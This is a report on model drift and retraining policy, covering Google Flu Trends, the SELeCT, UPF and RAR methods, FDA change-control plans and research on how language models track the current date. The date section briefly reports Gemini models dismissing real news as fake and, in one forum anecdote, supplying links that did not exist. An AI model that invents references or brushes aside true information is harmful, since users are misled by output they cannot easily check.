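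SELeCT, described by Halstead, Koh and colleagues (2024) in *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts*, checks every stored classifier at each new case. Most earlier systems, they point out, search their stored models only after a drift alarm. If the current model gets slightly worse while an old one has become much better, no alarm sounds and the system keeps the current model. SELeCT combines two estimates: how well recent data fits the conditions in which each model used to work, and how often that model has followed the current one before. If winter has followed autumn several times, SELeCT needs less evidence to make that switch again. To avoid switching back and forth because of noise, it changes models only when another has been clearly more probable over a run of recent cases.

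Halstead and colleagues scored SELeCT by kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect prediction. On artificial data with complicated rules, SELeCT scored 0.50, compared with 0.35 for the best earlier method and 0.56 for a system that always knew the right model. On survey data, SELeCT scored 0.25, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary model that never switched and 0.27 for perfect switching. Recalling earlier models could therefore add little on the survey data, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Even the real datasets had artificial recurrences, because the researchers arranged the records so that each state appeared three times.

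Researchers tested the two methods on different tasks, so their scores are not comparable. In practice, the methods differ in the information they need. The Continuous Evolution Pool can switch as soon as recent values change, but it can't distinguish two states with the same mean and spread. SELeCT can also use the relation between inputs and outcomes, but its tests assume that outcomes arrive immediately. If outcomes arrived a month late, it might not recognise the start of winter until January.

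*AiGAS-dEVL-RC* (Arostegi, Bilbao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for streams whose outcomes arrive very late or never. The method summarises the shape of the incoming data and recalls an old state if the current shape overlaps enough with a stored one. It could recognise an influenza season by its patients but, like any method that uses only inputs, it could not recognise the return of an old admission policy.

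### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate influenza levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the official figure, the percentage of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, after a delay of one to two weeks, while Google's estimate lagged by about one day.

To build the model, the developers compared 50 million common searches with the CDC's weekly figures from 2003 to 2007 and kept the 45 that together matched best. They used only weeks in the influenza season because the CDC published no figures for the rest of the year. On new data from 2007 and 2008, the model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures.

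The method could not distinguish searches about influenza from searches about other things that happen in winter. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best matches, though it was not in the final model. The searches that remained were less obviously irrelevant, but few were about influenza itself. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reports that 42% of the model's search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia. Related diseases such as strep throat made up 16%, antibiotics 12%, and influenza symptoms 8%.

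A new influenza virus, H1N1, began to spread in spring 2009, outside the usual season. People searched for complications less than the model assumed for that level of illness, and Flu Trends missed the wave. In September 2009, Google replaced the model with one trained partly on data from the pandemic's first months. The new model used about 160 searches, and searches about symptoms made up most of the volume. Olson and colleagues compared both models with the official data. In the table, "excess" means the total illness above the seasonal baseline over the wave.

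| Wave and model | Official peak | Flu Trends peak | Flu Trends excess as share of official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Autumn 2009, updated | 7.7% | 7.1% | 74% |
| Winter 2012–13, updated | 6.1% | 10.6% | 268% |

Correlation hid these failures because it measures whether two curves rise and fall together and ignores their height. For the original model in the spring wave, Cook and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.29, while the figures from Olson and colleagues imply about 0.95. The two teams used slightly different weeks, and Cook and colleagues left out two weeks of intense news coverage. Even with a correlation of 0.95, the model missed 97% of the excess illness. The updated model's correlation of 0.945 for the same wave doesn't show that it could have predicted the wave, since that wave was in its training data.

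The overestimates began well before the 2012–13 season. From August 2011, Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Alarming news reports may have led healthy people to search for influenza, but they are unlikely to explain two years of errors. Google's search engine also began to suggest related searches in 2011 and possible diagnoses in 2012. Both changes could have increased the searches that the model counted, even if flu cases had not risen.

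The American model in Google Flu Trends ran for four years without a major correction, although official figures that Google could have used to correct it appeared every week. Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated the models every year, but *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) describes the American model as almost static, with no retraining after 2009. The 2024 description is slightly overstated, because *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports a recalibration for the 2013–14 season.

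Flu Trends' errors could be corrected because they varied with the time of year and one week's error helped predict the next. On weeks not used for fitting, Flu Trends was off by an average of 0.49 percentage points. A simple forecast from older CDC figures and the time of year was off by 0.31. Combining Flu Trends and its recent errors with the CDC figures and the time of year reduced the average error to 0.23.

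A later model called ARGO made this kind of correction routine. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015) tested it on past data from March 2009 to July 2015, giving it only the official reports up to the previous week. On average, ARGO was more accurate than all the alternatives tested, including Flu Trends and a rule that repeats last week's official figure, even when the researchers repeated the test with 25 differing versions of the search data. ARGO refits its weights every week on the latest 104 weeks, according to *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance*, which applied it in eight Latin American countries. Past seasons and recent official figures also reduce the effect of spikes in searches after news reports.

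Two years is a short history for a seasonal baseline, but that probably matters less for ARGO because it also starts from a recent official figure. Although that figure is a week or two old, it reflects influenza at any time of year, so even a forecast that only repeated it would have shown the spring wave of 2009 soon after it began.

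## When should a deployed model be retrained?

ARGO's weekly refits and the almost static Google Flu Trends model are two extremes. Most operators need something in between, because retraining costs money and takes time, and the new model can be worse than the old one. There are also other ways to respond to a drift alarm.

### What each response assumes

| Response | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
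| Do nothing | The model still works, or the change will end before a fix pays off |
| Recalibrate | The model still ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low |
| Retrain on a recent window | The old relation between inputs and outcomes no longer holds, and the new one will last |
| Retrain on all data | Older cases are still valid, and new ones fill gaps |
| Return to an earlier version | The latest update caused the problem, or earlier conditions have returned |
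| Alert a person | The data can't settle what happened, and a person can find out in time |

Of the changes at the invented hospital, only home monitoring requires retraining, and the result depends on which records the developers use. Suppose they have a year of old records, in which the hospital admitted 60% of breathless patients, and ten days of new ones, in which it admitted 40%. Training on all the records gives an estimated admission rate of 59.5%, which is barely an improvement, while training on only the new ones gives about 40%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. For a rare complication, though, ten days may contain so few cases that the outdated records are still more useful.

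Reusing an earlier model can also save money when old conditions return. In *An Efficient Model Maintenance Approach for MLOps*, Majidi, Khomh and colleagues (2024) reused stored models at about an eighth of the cost of periodic retraining, with similar accuracy.

### The break-even rule

Retraining pays if the errors it avoids over the remaining life of the change, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceed the cost of retraining:

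(D − d) × n × e > C

Here D is the number of days the change will continue, d is the number of days until the new model is in use, n is the number of errors the new model avoids per day, e is the cost of an error, and C is the cost of retraining.

Suppose a change causes 200 extra errors a day at $1 each, and a new model would avoid all of them. Retraining costs $3,000 and takes five days. If the change lasts 30 days, the new model works for 25 of them and saves $5,000, a net gain of $2,000. If the change is a season that ends after 12 days, the model saves $1,400 and the operator loses $1,600. Retraining breaks even if the change lasts 20 days.

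The operator rarely knows how long a change will last. If it is equally likely to last 12 or 30 days, the average saving is $3,200, so retraining is barely worthwhile. Waiting until day 12 to find out doesn't help, because a model ordered then would be in use for only 13 days and save $2,600.

A cheaper response can change whether retraining is worthwhile. Suppose recalibration costs $200, takes one day and removes half of the extra errors. Its net savings are $900 over 12 days and $2,700 over 30, more than those from retraining in both cases. Doing both would save at most another $2,500, which is less than the cost of retraining.

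If a diagnosis shows that a change is harmless, as in Oda's covariate shift test, n is close to zero and even cheap retraining gains almost nothing.

### Forecasting whether a new model will pay off

To apply the rule, an operator has to predict the accuracy of a model that doesn't exist yet. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, do this by extending a temporal drift matrix into the future. They divide time into periods and define the total cost of a retraining schedule as

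α × (number of retrains) + Σ (error rate of the model in use in each period)

The relative cost of retraining, α, is C/(eN), where C is the cost of one retrain, e is the cost of one wrong prediction, and N is the number of predictions per period. If α is 0.9, one retrain costs as much as getting 90% of a period's predictions wrong.

The researchers also derive a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile. If each retrain costs α and one more period of data changes a model's error rate by at most L, the best schedule over T periods should have no more than T − √(α/L) retrains. With eight periods, an α of 0.9 and an L of 0.01, the limit is below zero, so the operator should never retrain. The formula is slightly too strict when retraining costs little. If each retrain costs 0.005 and lowers the error rate by 0.01 in its first period, retraining in all eight periods is best, but the formula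 allows only seven retrains.

The UPF method fits a simple regression to the error rates of earlier models on later data. It uses this regression to forecast the cost of retraining now and the cost of keeping the current model, each with a range of uncertainty. For each option, it then takes a pessimistic estimate that the actual cost should exceed only 5% of the time, and it chooses the option with the lower estimate.

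Regol and colleagues tested UPF on five real and two artificial datasets. The table gives results for electricity prices. CARA is an earlier method that also accounts for the cost of retraining, and the fixed schedule retrains at the frequency that would have worked best in the past.

| Policy | Retrains at price 0.9 | Total cost | Retrains at price 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN alarm | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
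| Fixed schedule | 1.0 | 3.34 | 1.0 | 2.54 |
| CARA | 0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN retrained equally often at both prices because drift detectors ignore the price of retraining. UPF adjusted to the price, but at the low price it retrained less than half as often as would have been best. Its 0.09 cost advantage over CARA at the high price is doubtful. Neither CARA nor perfect foresight retrained at that price, so their costs should have been equal, but they differ by 0.10, which is more than UPF's advantage.

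Averaged over a range of prices, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. CARA did better on the seventh, flight delays, although according to the paper's abstract, UPF consistently outperformed existing methods on all seven.

### Schedules and triggers

Many companies retrain on a fixed schedule. Waiting for a trigger, such as a drift alarm, seems more efficient because it saves retraining for when something has changed. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two approaches in 3,933 simulated runs with a limited budget and a delay before each new model came into use.

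Each artificial stream had 10,000 cases, and the relation between inputs and outcomes changed halfway through. The operator could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times, and in the main tests a new model took 11 to 520 cases to come into use. The table gives accuracy after the change for a linear classifier that stayed fixed between retrains.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
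| Fixed schedule | 70% | 71% | 56% |
| Error rate above a threshold | 62% | 61% | 60% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61% | 55% | 58% |
| Never retrain | 49% | 50% | 53% |

The schedule was clearly more accurate than the triggers after sudden and gradual changes. The triggers did better when two states alternated every 1,000 cases, but that difference was not statistically significant. The schedule also had the highest average accuracy on two real datasets, one of network attacks and one of loan defaults.

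The triggers failed for different reasons. ADWIN often missed gradual change and left most of its retraining budget unused. The error threshold used up its budget too early, and when new models came into use quickly, it had no retrains left by the time the change came.

The threshold explains much of this. The model's normal error rate was 23.8%, and the system retrained when the rate over the last 200 cases exceeded 27%. With 200 cases, chance alone gives the error rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so even a stable model's error rate would exceed the threshold about one-seventh of the time. Dasari's results are therefore strong evidence against a poorly set trigger but weaker evidence against triggers in general.

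Another result supports this reading. When there was a delay of 520 cases before a new model came into use, the threshold policy's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49% to 72%, slightly above the schedule's average. The system couldn't start a retrain while another was in progress, so the delay kept it from wasting its budget. An operator could get the same benefit by setting a minimum time between retrains.

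Delays can also disrupt a retraining schedule. If a system is scheduled to retrain every 500 cases but each retrain takes 520 cases to finish, it skips every other retrain and uses only half its retraining budget. Operators can avoid this by making the interval longer than the delay.

When the model learned from every new case as it arrived, accuracy on the artificial streams was about 77% under every retraining policy, including never retraining. This worked because labels arrived without delay. Updating after every case leaves no time to test each change before it affects predictions.

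Regol and colleagues found less support for schedules. ADWIN at its stricter setting had a lower total cost than the fixed schedule on six of seven datasets, averaged over the range of retraining costs they tested. Their tests had no deployment delay and no fixed budget, and they set the schedule using only a few past periods. Schedules therefore seem most useful when retraining is cheap, or when changes are frequent or too slow to set off an alarm. A well-tuned trigger is more useful when retraining is expensive and changes are rare.

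### Adding alerts and rollback

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called RAR that can retrain a model, alert a person or return to the previous model. It retrains only if a detector has raised an alarm, enough outcomes have arrived and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If there are signs of trouble but one of these conditions is not met, it sends an alert.

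A new model then has to pass a trial, which software engineers call a canary release. It handles a fifth of the cases until 300 of their outcomes are known, and then all cases until another 600 outcomes are known. The system returns to the old model if the new one does clearly worse or the inputs look corrupted.

The researchers compared RAR with simpler policies on eight real data streams and five they made by adding changes to real ones. Outcomes arrived 800 cases late. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus the penalties for its actions, measured in errors. The penalty for a rollback was 20% of the penalty for a retrain, and the penalty for an alert was 5%.

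When a retrain counted the same as one error, a fixed retraining schedule had the best average score on seven streams, and retraining after every ADWIN alarm had the best on the other six. One of those six was a stream of poker hands with almost no drift, on which the schedule retrained 379 times without benefit. When a retrain counted as much as 200 errors, retraining after alarms ranked higher on average than the schedule.

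RAR did better when a retrain counted as many errors, up to a limit. On four streams, it beat the schedule, the alarms and never retraining when that number fell within a certain range, which was 41 to 1,013 errors on one stream and 162 to 1,984 on another. Below the range, RAR's caution about retraining did more harm than good, and above it, never retraining was best. In the worked example, a retrain counts as 3,000 errors, which is above all four ranges.

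RAR is also slow. Waiting for outcomes and completing the trial takes about 6,400 cases, which is 32 days at a hospital with 200 arrivals a day. A change that lasts 30 days would be over before the system had fully adopted the new model.

The trial usually did more harm than good. Removing it, which also removed any chance of rollback, raised RAR's score on 11 of 13 streams when each retrain counted as one error, the lowest penalty discussed here. Many new models that would have helped had failed the trial. But the score treats all errors as equally bad, so it may undervalue protection against a rare, dangerous failure.

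The study provides little evidence about alerting people because no person, real or simulated, ever responded to an alert. An alert was a log entry that carried a cost and made the system monitor more closely for a while. A policy that could only send alerts made the same predictions as one that did nothing, so it never scored better. Sadeghian and colleagues planned to test RAR without alerts but dropped the test because their software couldn't remove the alerts cleanly. The study also tied the cost of an alert to the cost of a retrain, which is unrealistic because a doctor's time doesn't become cheaper when computing does.

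RAR did avoid unnecessary retraining. Before the sudden change in one stream, it retrained twice, while the alarm policy retrained 17 times. Some of those early retrains may have been justified, because the underlying real data was also changing.

### How automatic retraining goes wrong

A system that retrains soon after a change has little new data to train on. RAR starts when it has about 1,900 outcomes, while the simpler policies train on 2,700. Waiting for more data can also hurt. When the researchers raised the window from 2,700 to 4,000 cases, RAR's score rose by an average of about 3,100 on one group of four streams but fell by about 43,500 on two streams of insect sensor data. The insect data kept changing, so some of it was out of date by the time the window was full.

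Corrupted inputs are another risk, as when a laboratory starts reporting a test in different units. Sadeghian and colleagues built RAR's rollback partly for this case, but it didn't help in their main test, where the corruption was too subtle for the input checks to catch. RAR was right about 56% of the time, compared with 61% for retraining after every alarm and 54% for doing nothing. The corruption in that test never ended, so a model that had adapted to it could keep working. If someone had repaired the inputs a week later, the adapted model might have failed.

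Feedback can also be biased. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a model that wrongly rejects one kind of applicant never gets the data that would correct it. In medicine, developers might assume that a model's output was right because a doctor accepted it. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, had four readers at each of two British hospital trusts review 180 chest X-rays over three months and accept or reject an AI system's findings. The readers at one site accepted more of the findings over time, even though the AI systems did not change.

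Luis and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. But the study had very few readers and didn't check their decisions against a correct diagnosis, so the readers may instead have become better at the task. Anyone who retrained a system on these decisions could mistake growing trust for growing accuracy.

People can also manipulate feedback. If an email filter retrains on users' reports, spammers can open accounts and mark their own messages as legitimate. Testing each new model on a fixed set of trusted examples gives some protection, but the set becomes outdated.

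A model's predictions can change the outcomes it later learns from. Suppose 100 patients each have a 50% risk of sepsis. The model raises an alert for each of them, and early treatment prevents 60% of the cases, so the hospital records 20 cases instead of 50. A model retrained on these records learns that such patients have a 20% risk. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the alerts stop and 50 of the next 100 patients develop sepsis. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats. Recording who received treatment helps developers see the problem, but they still have to estimate what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

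A new model can also be more accurate overall but less accurate for a smaller group. Suppose the smaller group makes up a tenth of patients, and the old model is right for 80% of patients in each group. The new model is right for 84% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one. Its overall accuracy is 81.6%, so it would pass a test of overall accuracy. A trial with 300 outcomes would include only about 30 patients from the smaller group, and the new model would make about six more errors on them than the old one. Sadeghian and colleagues warn that retraining based only on overall figures can entrench such harm, and they recommend adding conditions for subgroups.

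### Limits on updating medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI systems before companies can sell them as medical devices. A significant change normally requires a new application, which makes frequent retraining impractical. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get approval for certain changes in advance.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts:

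- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The maker of a sepsis alert might plan to recalibrate it every year on each hospital's records. The plan could require a minimum number of recent cases, set the lowest acceptable accuracy for each age group, and specify when to restore the old version. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some changes still need a new application. For instance, a manufacturer couldn't use a plan for yearly recalibration to start predicting a different disease.

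These plans address several of the failures above, but only if the manufacturer writes suitable tests into them. They also cover only medical devices, so a forecast that a hospital uses just to plan its beds would probably fall outside the rules.

The FDA's final guidance of August 2025 replaced its December 2024 version. The guidance is not legally binding, although a 2022 law explicitly authorizes the FDA to approve predetermined change control plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August 2026, IMDRF, an international forum of regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* to help other countries adopt such plans.

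The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime is still a draft from January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finish it in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The rules for generative AI, which includes language models, are at an earlier stage. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on how it should assess such devices before release and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

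## Do language models know what time it is?

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's language model Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it would not accept that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes his account, in which the model called news articles and Wikipedia entries fake and pointed to details in Google's image results as signs that the images were AI-generated. Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, the model accepted the date.

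Press reports, including Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) and Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025), linked the error to training data that stopped in 2024. Karpathy also suspected an outdated system prompt. If the system prompt did give an old date, the model put its operator's information ahead of a user's, which is usually what operators want.

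After the release, however, Gemini 3 also treated correct dates as doubtful. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), Alice Blair describes asking it to edit a newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model's summarised reasoning treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (February 2026) describes similar behaviour with search switched on. When asked about the leading language models, Gemini 3 found pages about GPT-5.2 and classed them as speculation about the future. Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable, so the behaviour mainly wasted computation.

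In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a user of Google's developer forum describes how Gemini offered to add references to the user's website and supplied links that didn't exist. Gemini then explained why it had thought 2026 was in the future, although a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by claiming that crabs are fictional, the model may fall back on its training data. A model can also treat a true date or real news as fictional if its training data ended earlier.

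In January 2026, several systems had the right year but still got a simple question wrong. In *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, Landymore (2026) asked whether 2027 was next year. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, answered that the current year was 2026 and that next year was therefore 2028. Another time, they gave the current year as 2025. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also first answered no but corrected themselves in the same reply. Gemini 3 answered correctly.

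One possible explanation is that "2027 is next year" was false until 2026, so a model trained on earlier text may begin its answer with "no" before it has used the date in its prompt. This is a guess, and it wouldn't explain why AI Overviews failed to correct itself. Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) reports that the product had made a similar mistake in May 2025, when it answered that the year was not 2025.

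The same model can also give different dates in different products. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), one user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date in Google's consumer app but gave May 2024 in AI Studio, a tool for developers. Another user suggested that the app looks the date up.

### The stated year and the tense year

A model can have more than one estimate of the current year. In the study introduced in the first section, van Adrichem and colleagues compared the year a model gives when asked with the year implied by its verb tenses. People write "in 1960 there was" and "in 2060 there will be", so a model that learns to predict the next word also learns roughly which years are in the past.

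The researchers gave each model the words "In 1950 there", then "In 1951 there", and so on up to 2050. For each year y, they compared the probabilities of the verbs that could come next. The tense year is the first year for which

P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

Suppose a model gives past-tense verbs 80% of the probability for 2021, 60% for 2022 and 40% for 2023, and gives the rest to the other verbs. Its tense year is 2023, the first of these years for which the other verbs are more likely than the past-tense ones.

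They first tested 13 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. On average, the tense year was 0.85 years, or about ten months, away from the year the model's training data ended. It was too early in eight of the 13 models.

This average seems more precise than it is, because the 13 models' data ended in only two calendar years, 2020 for five models and 2023 for eight. Answering "2023" for every model would have been off by 1.15 years on average. The test does separate the two groups, since the tense year was 2019 or 2020 for the models with data ending in 2020 and between 2021 and 2024 for those with data ending in 2023.

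A version of the test that also names the month had an average error of 0.75 years. Over half of the error came from one model, OLMo2-7B, whose implied date was January 2029. The other 12 models were off by less than five months on average.

The tense year comes from the text used in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict words. The Allen Institute for AI pretrains its OLMo 2 models in two stages, with different data in each. Between the stages, the tense year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The researchers also counted how often each year appeared with each tense in samples of the training text, and the year implied by those counts rose too.

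Base models' answers about the current year vary widely with the wording of the prompt. Across ten differently worded prompts, the smaller OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After fine-tuning (further training on example conversations), every year it gave was 2023.

To find out why, van Adrichem and colleagues altered the examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. Training a model to answer questions therefore seems to make it state a consistent year, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year it states.

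A person who had lost track of time might work out the year from the latest events they remembered, but the OLMo 2 models were bad at recalling such events. Researchers asked them for the most recent case of 18 recurring events, such as the last Summer Olympics. The base models gave an answer that was current in 2023, when their data ended, 4% of the time, and a real but older answer 81% of the time. The fine-tuned models gave a current answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time.

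The model's choice of tense and the year it states also depend on different parts of the network. In OLMo2-7B, the researchers found a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the last token of the year, that controls tense. Copying the value along this direction from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another could switch the verb's tense. They found no such common mechanism for the stated year. The parts of the network that affected it when disabled varied with the wording of the question.

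### Can developers change both?

The 94.6% success rate for prompts in the first section comes from a version of OLMo2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The researchers trained this version with a year in its system prompt, then gave it each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year, 351 in all. Its tense year matched the prompt in only six cases (1.7%). Without the special training, the model's stated year matched in 50.7% of cases and its tense year in 1.4%.

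The tense year of both versions stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt. For example, when the prompt gave the year as 1988, the specially trained model stated 1988, but its tense year was 2022.

Larger models gave mixed results. The table shows how often each notion of the year exactly matched the prompt. Google makes the Gemma 3 models and Alibaba makes the Qwen3.5 models. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

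| Model | Stated year matches | Tense year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 31% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that prompting fails to shift the tense year across model families and sizes. That is too strong for the largest Qwen model, which matched more than half of the 351 years exactly, and an answer one year off counts as a failure. Size isn't the whole explanation, though, because Gemma 3 27B did worse than Gemma 3 12B on both measures. The study can't tell us how today's leading models would do.

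Fine-tuning moved the tense year in some cases. The researchers made eight versions of OLMo2-1B by shifting all the years in the fine-tuning examples, so that 2023 became a different year for each version. The stated year was within one year of the target in all eight. The table shows the tense years.

| Target year | Tense year after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 1988, 2005, 2008 or 2017 | 2020 in all four versions |
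| 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2022 |

According to the paper, the tense year falls back to about 2020 for targets outside the range 2017 to 2041, but the version with a target of 2058 reached 2050. The results seem to depend more on direction, since moving the tense year forward by up to 35 years mostly worked and moving it back didn't. However, the versions aimed at 2041 and 2058 also had the worst overall match between years and tenses, so fine-tuning may have disrupted their grammar instead of cleanly shifting the year they treat as the present.

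The most precise method was weight editing, which changes selected parameters directly. Edits aimed at the tense year brought it within six years of the target in all eight cases, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year hit every target and left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. The researchers don't report applying both edits to the same model, which would be the obvious next test.

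None of these experiments shows that a wrong tense year harms users. A nurse who asks for a patient's age needs the model to subtract from the right year, but the study didn't test subtraction, scheduling or the choice of search terms. Gemini 3's doubts may come from a tense year stuck in 2024, but the researchers didn't test that model. To establish a link, someone would have to edit a model's tense year and check whether its answers to practical questions about dates change.

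### Why announced and measured cutoffs differ

Companies usually announce a single knowledge cutoff, but a model's knowledge rarely stops on one day. *Dated Data*, a 2024 paper, introduced a way to measure what it called the effective cutoff. The method tests a model on versions of Wikipedia articles from different months and finds the month whose text the model predicts best. RedPajama-7B, whose training data ended in June 2023, predicted the June 2019 versions best.

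*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two causes that *Dated Data* identified. Large collections of web pages contain a great deal of old text even when they are new, and developers' attempts to remove duplicates often fail. A collection from 2023 can therefore contain many copies of an article as it stood in 2019 and few of the current version.

van Adrichem and colleagues treat the gap between this estimate and the end of the training data as an error. By that standard, the Wikipedia method was off by 2.71 years on average for their 13 models, compared with 0.85 for the tense year. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the Wikipedia method measures which version of the facts a model knows best. A model can have seen some text from late 2023 and still know the world of 2019 better.

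The Wikipedia method also needs the probability a model gives each word, which companies often keep private. Pęzik and colleagues instead asked each model 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They chose events that no one could reliably have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one, and the researchers used a statistical procedure to look for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. The table gives results for five of the models they tested.

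| Model | Announced cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

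Asking a model for its own cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, gave September 2021, almost three years before its announced cutoff. GPT-3.5 Turbo's announced cutoff was September 2021, so the newer model may have learned the date from text about older OpenAI models or text those models generated.

A knowledge cutoff can be gradual. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on questions about events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. Across the same three periods, it declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that breaks like the one in February 2023 may mark the end of separate training phases.

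Their results give a reason to doubt this. At least 11 models from nine companies had their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and the companies are unlikely to have all ended a training phase in the same eight days. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in a text source that all the companies use, would explain the coincidence better. The later breaks differ between models and are more informative.

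Even these can come before the true end of the training data. People go on writing about an event for months or years, so the training data contains much less about the last few weeks before the cutoff than about earlier periods. Fine-tuning can also make a model decline questions about recent events that it could at least partly answer. After its break, GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the time. The benchmark therefore measures how far forward in time a model can usefully answer from memory, which is probably what most operators need to know.

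### Can a prompt move the cutoff back?

Researchers sometimes want a model to answer using only information from before a certain date. Suppose a hospital wants to test whether a language model could have forecast last winter's admissions. It tells the model that today is 1 October 2025 and that it must ignore anything later. If the model's training data runs to June 2026, the data may include reports about that winter, and the instruction doesn't remove what the model learned from them. An accurate forecast could then reflect that training, even if the answer mentions no later event.

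Such an instruction can have a shallow effect. In experiments with OLMo2-1B, a prompt changed the year the small model stated but left its tenses almost unchanged. Google Cloud advises developers who want Gemini 3 to work only from the supplied text to declare that text the sole source of truth. This may stop the model from citing other facts, but the hospital couldn't tell from a forecast whether other facts had influenced it.

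A model whose training ended before the period in question is safer to use. To choose one, the hospital needs the latest date of any training data, including fine-tuning data, rather than the date after which the model's answers get worse. GPT-OSS-120B's answers got much worse after September 2023, but its announced cutoff is July 2024, so its training data could still include text about the winter of 2023–24.

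### Time that passes during a conversation

In the first section's example, a model used Monday's bed count to answer a nurse's question on Thursday. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make this kind of mistake. It also tested for the opposite mistake, looking something up again when it can't have changed.

Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 settings. In each one, the model has already used a tool to look something up or carry out a task, and the user then asks a question that the earlier result could answer. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from the researchers' examples, and the researchers then checked the conversations. Each conversation has three versions with different lengths of time before the last question, chosen according to how fast the setting changes.

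| Setting | Example | Typical gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Changes slowly | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes, 3 days, 3 months |
| Changes at a moderate rate | Hotel room availability | 3 minutes, 3 hours, 3 days |
| Changes fast | Stock market orders | 3 seconds, 3 minutes, 3 hours |

This gave 5,592 cases. For each one, at least five people judged whether the model should look the information up again or answer directly. Cheng and colleagues kept only the 3,016 cases with a clear preference.

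Each model's score was the average of how often it looked again when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people preferred that. A model that always looks again gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

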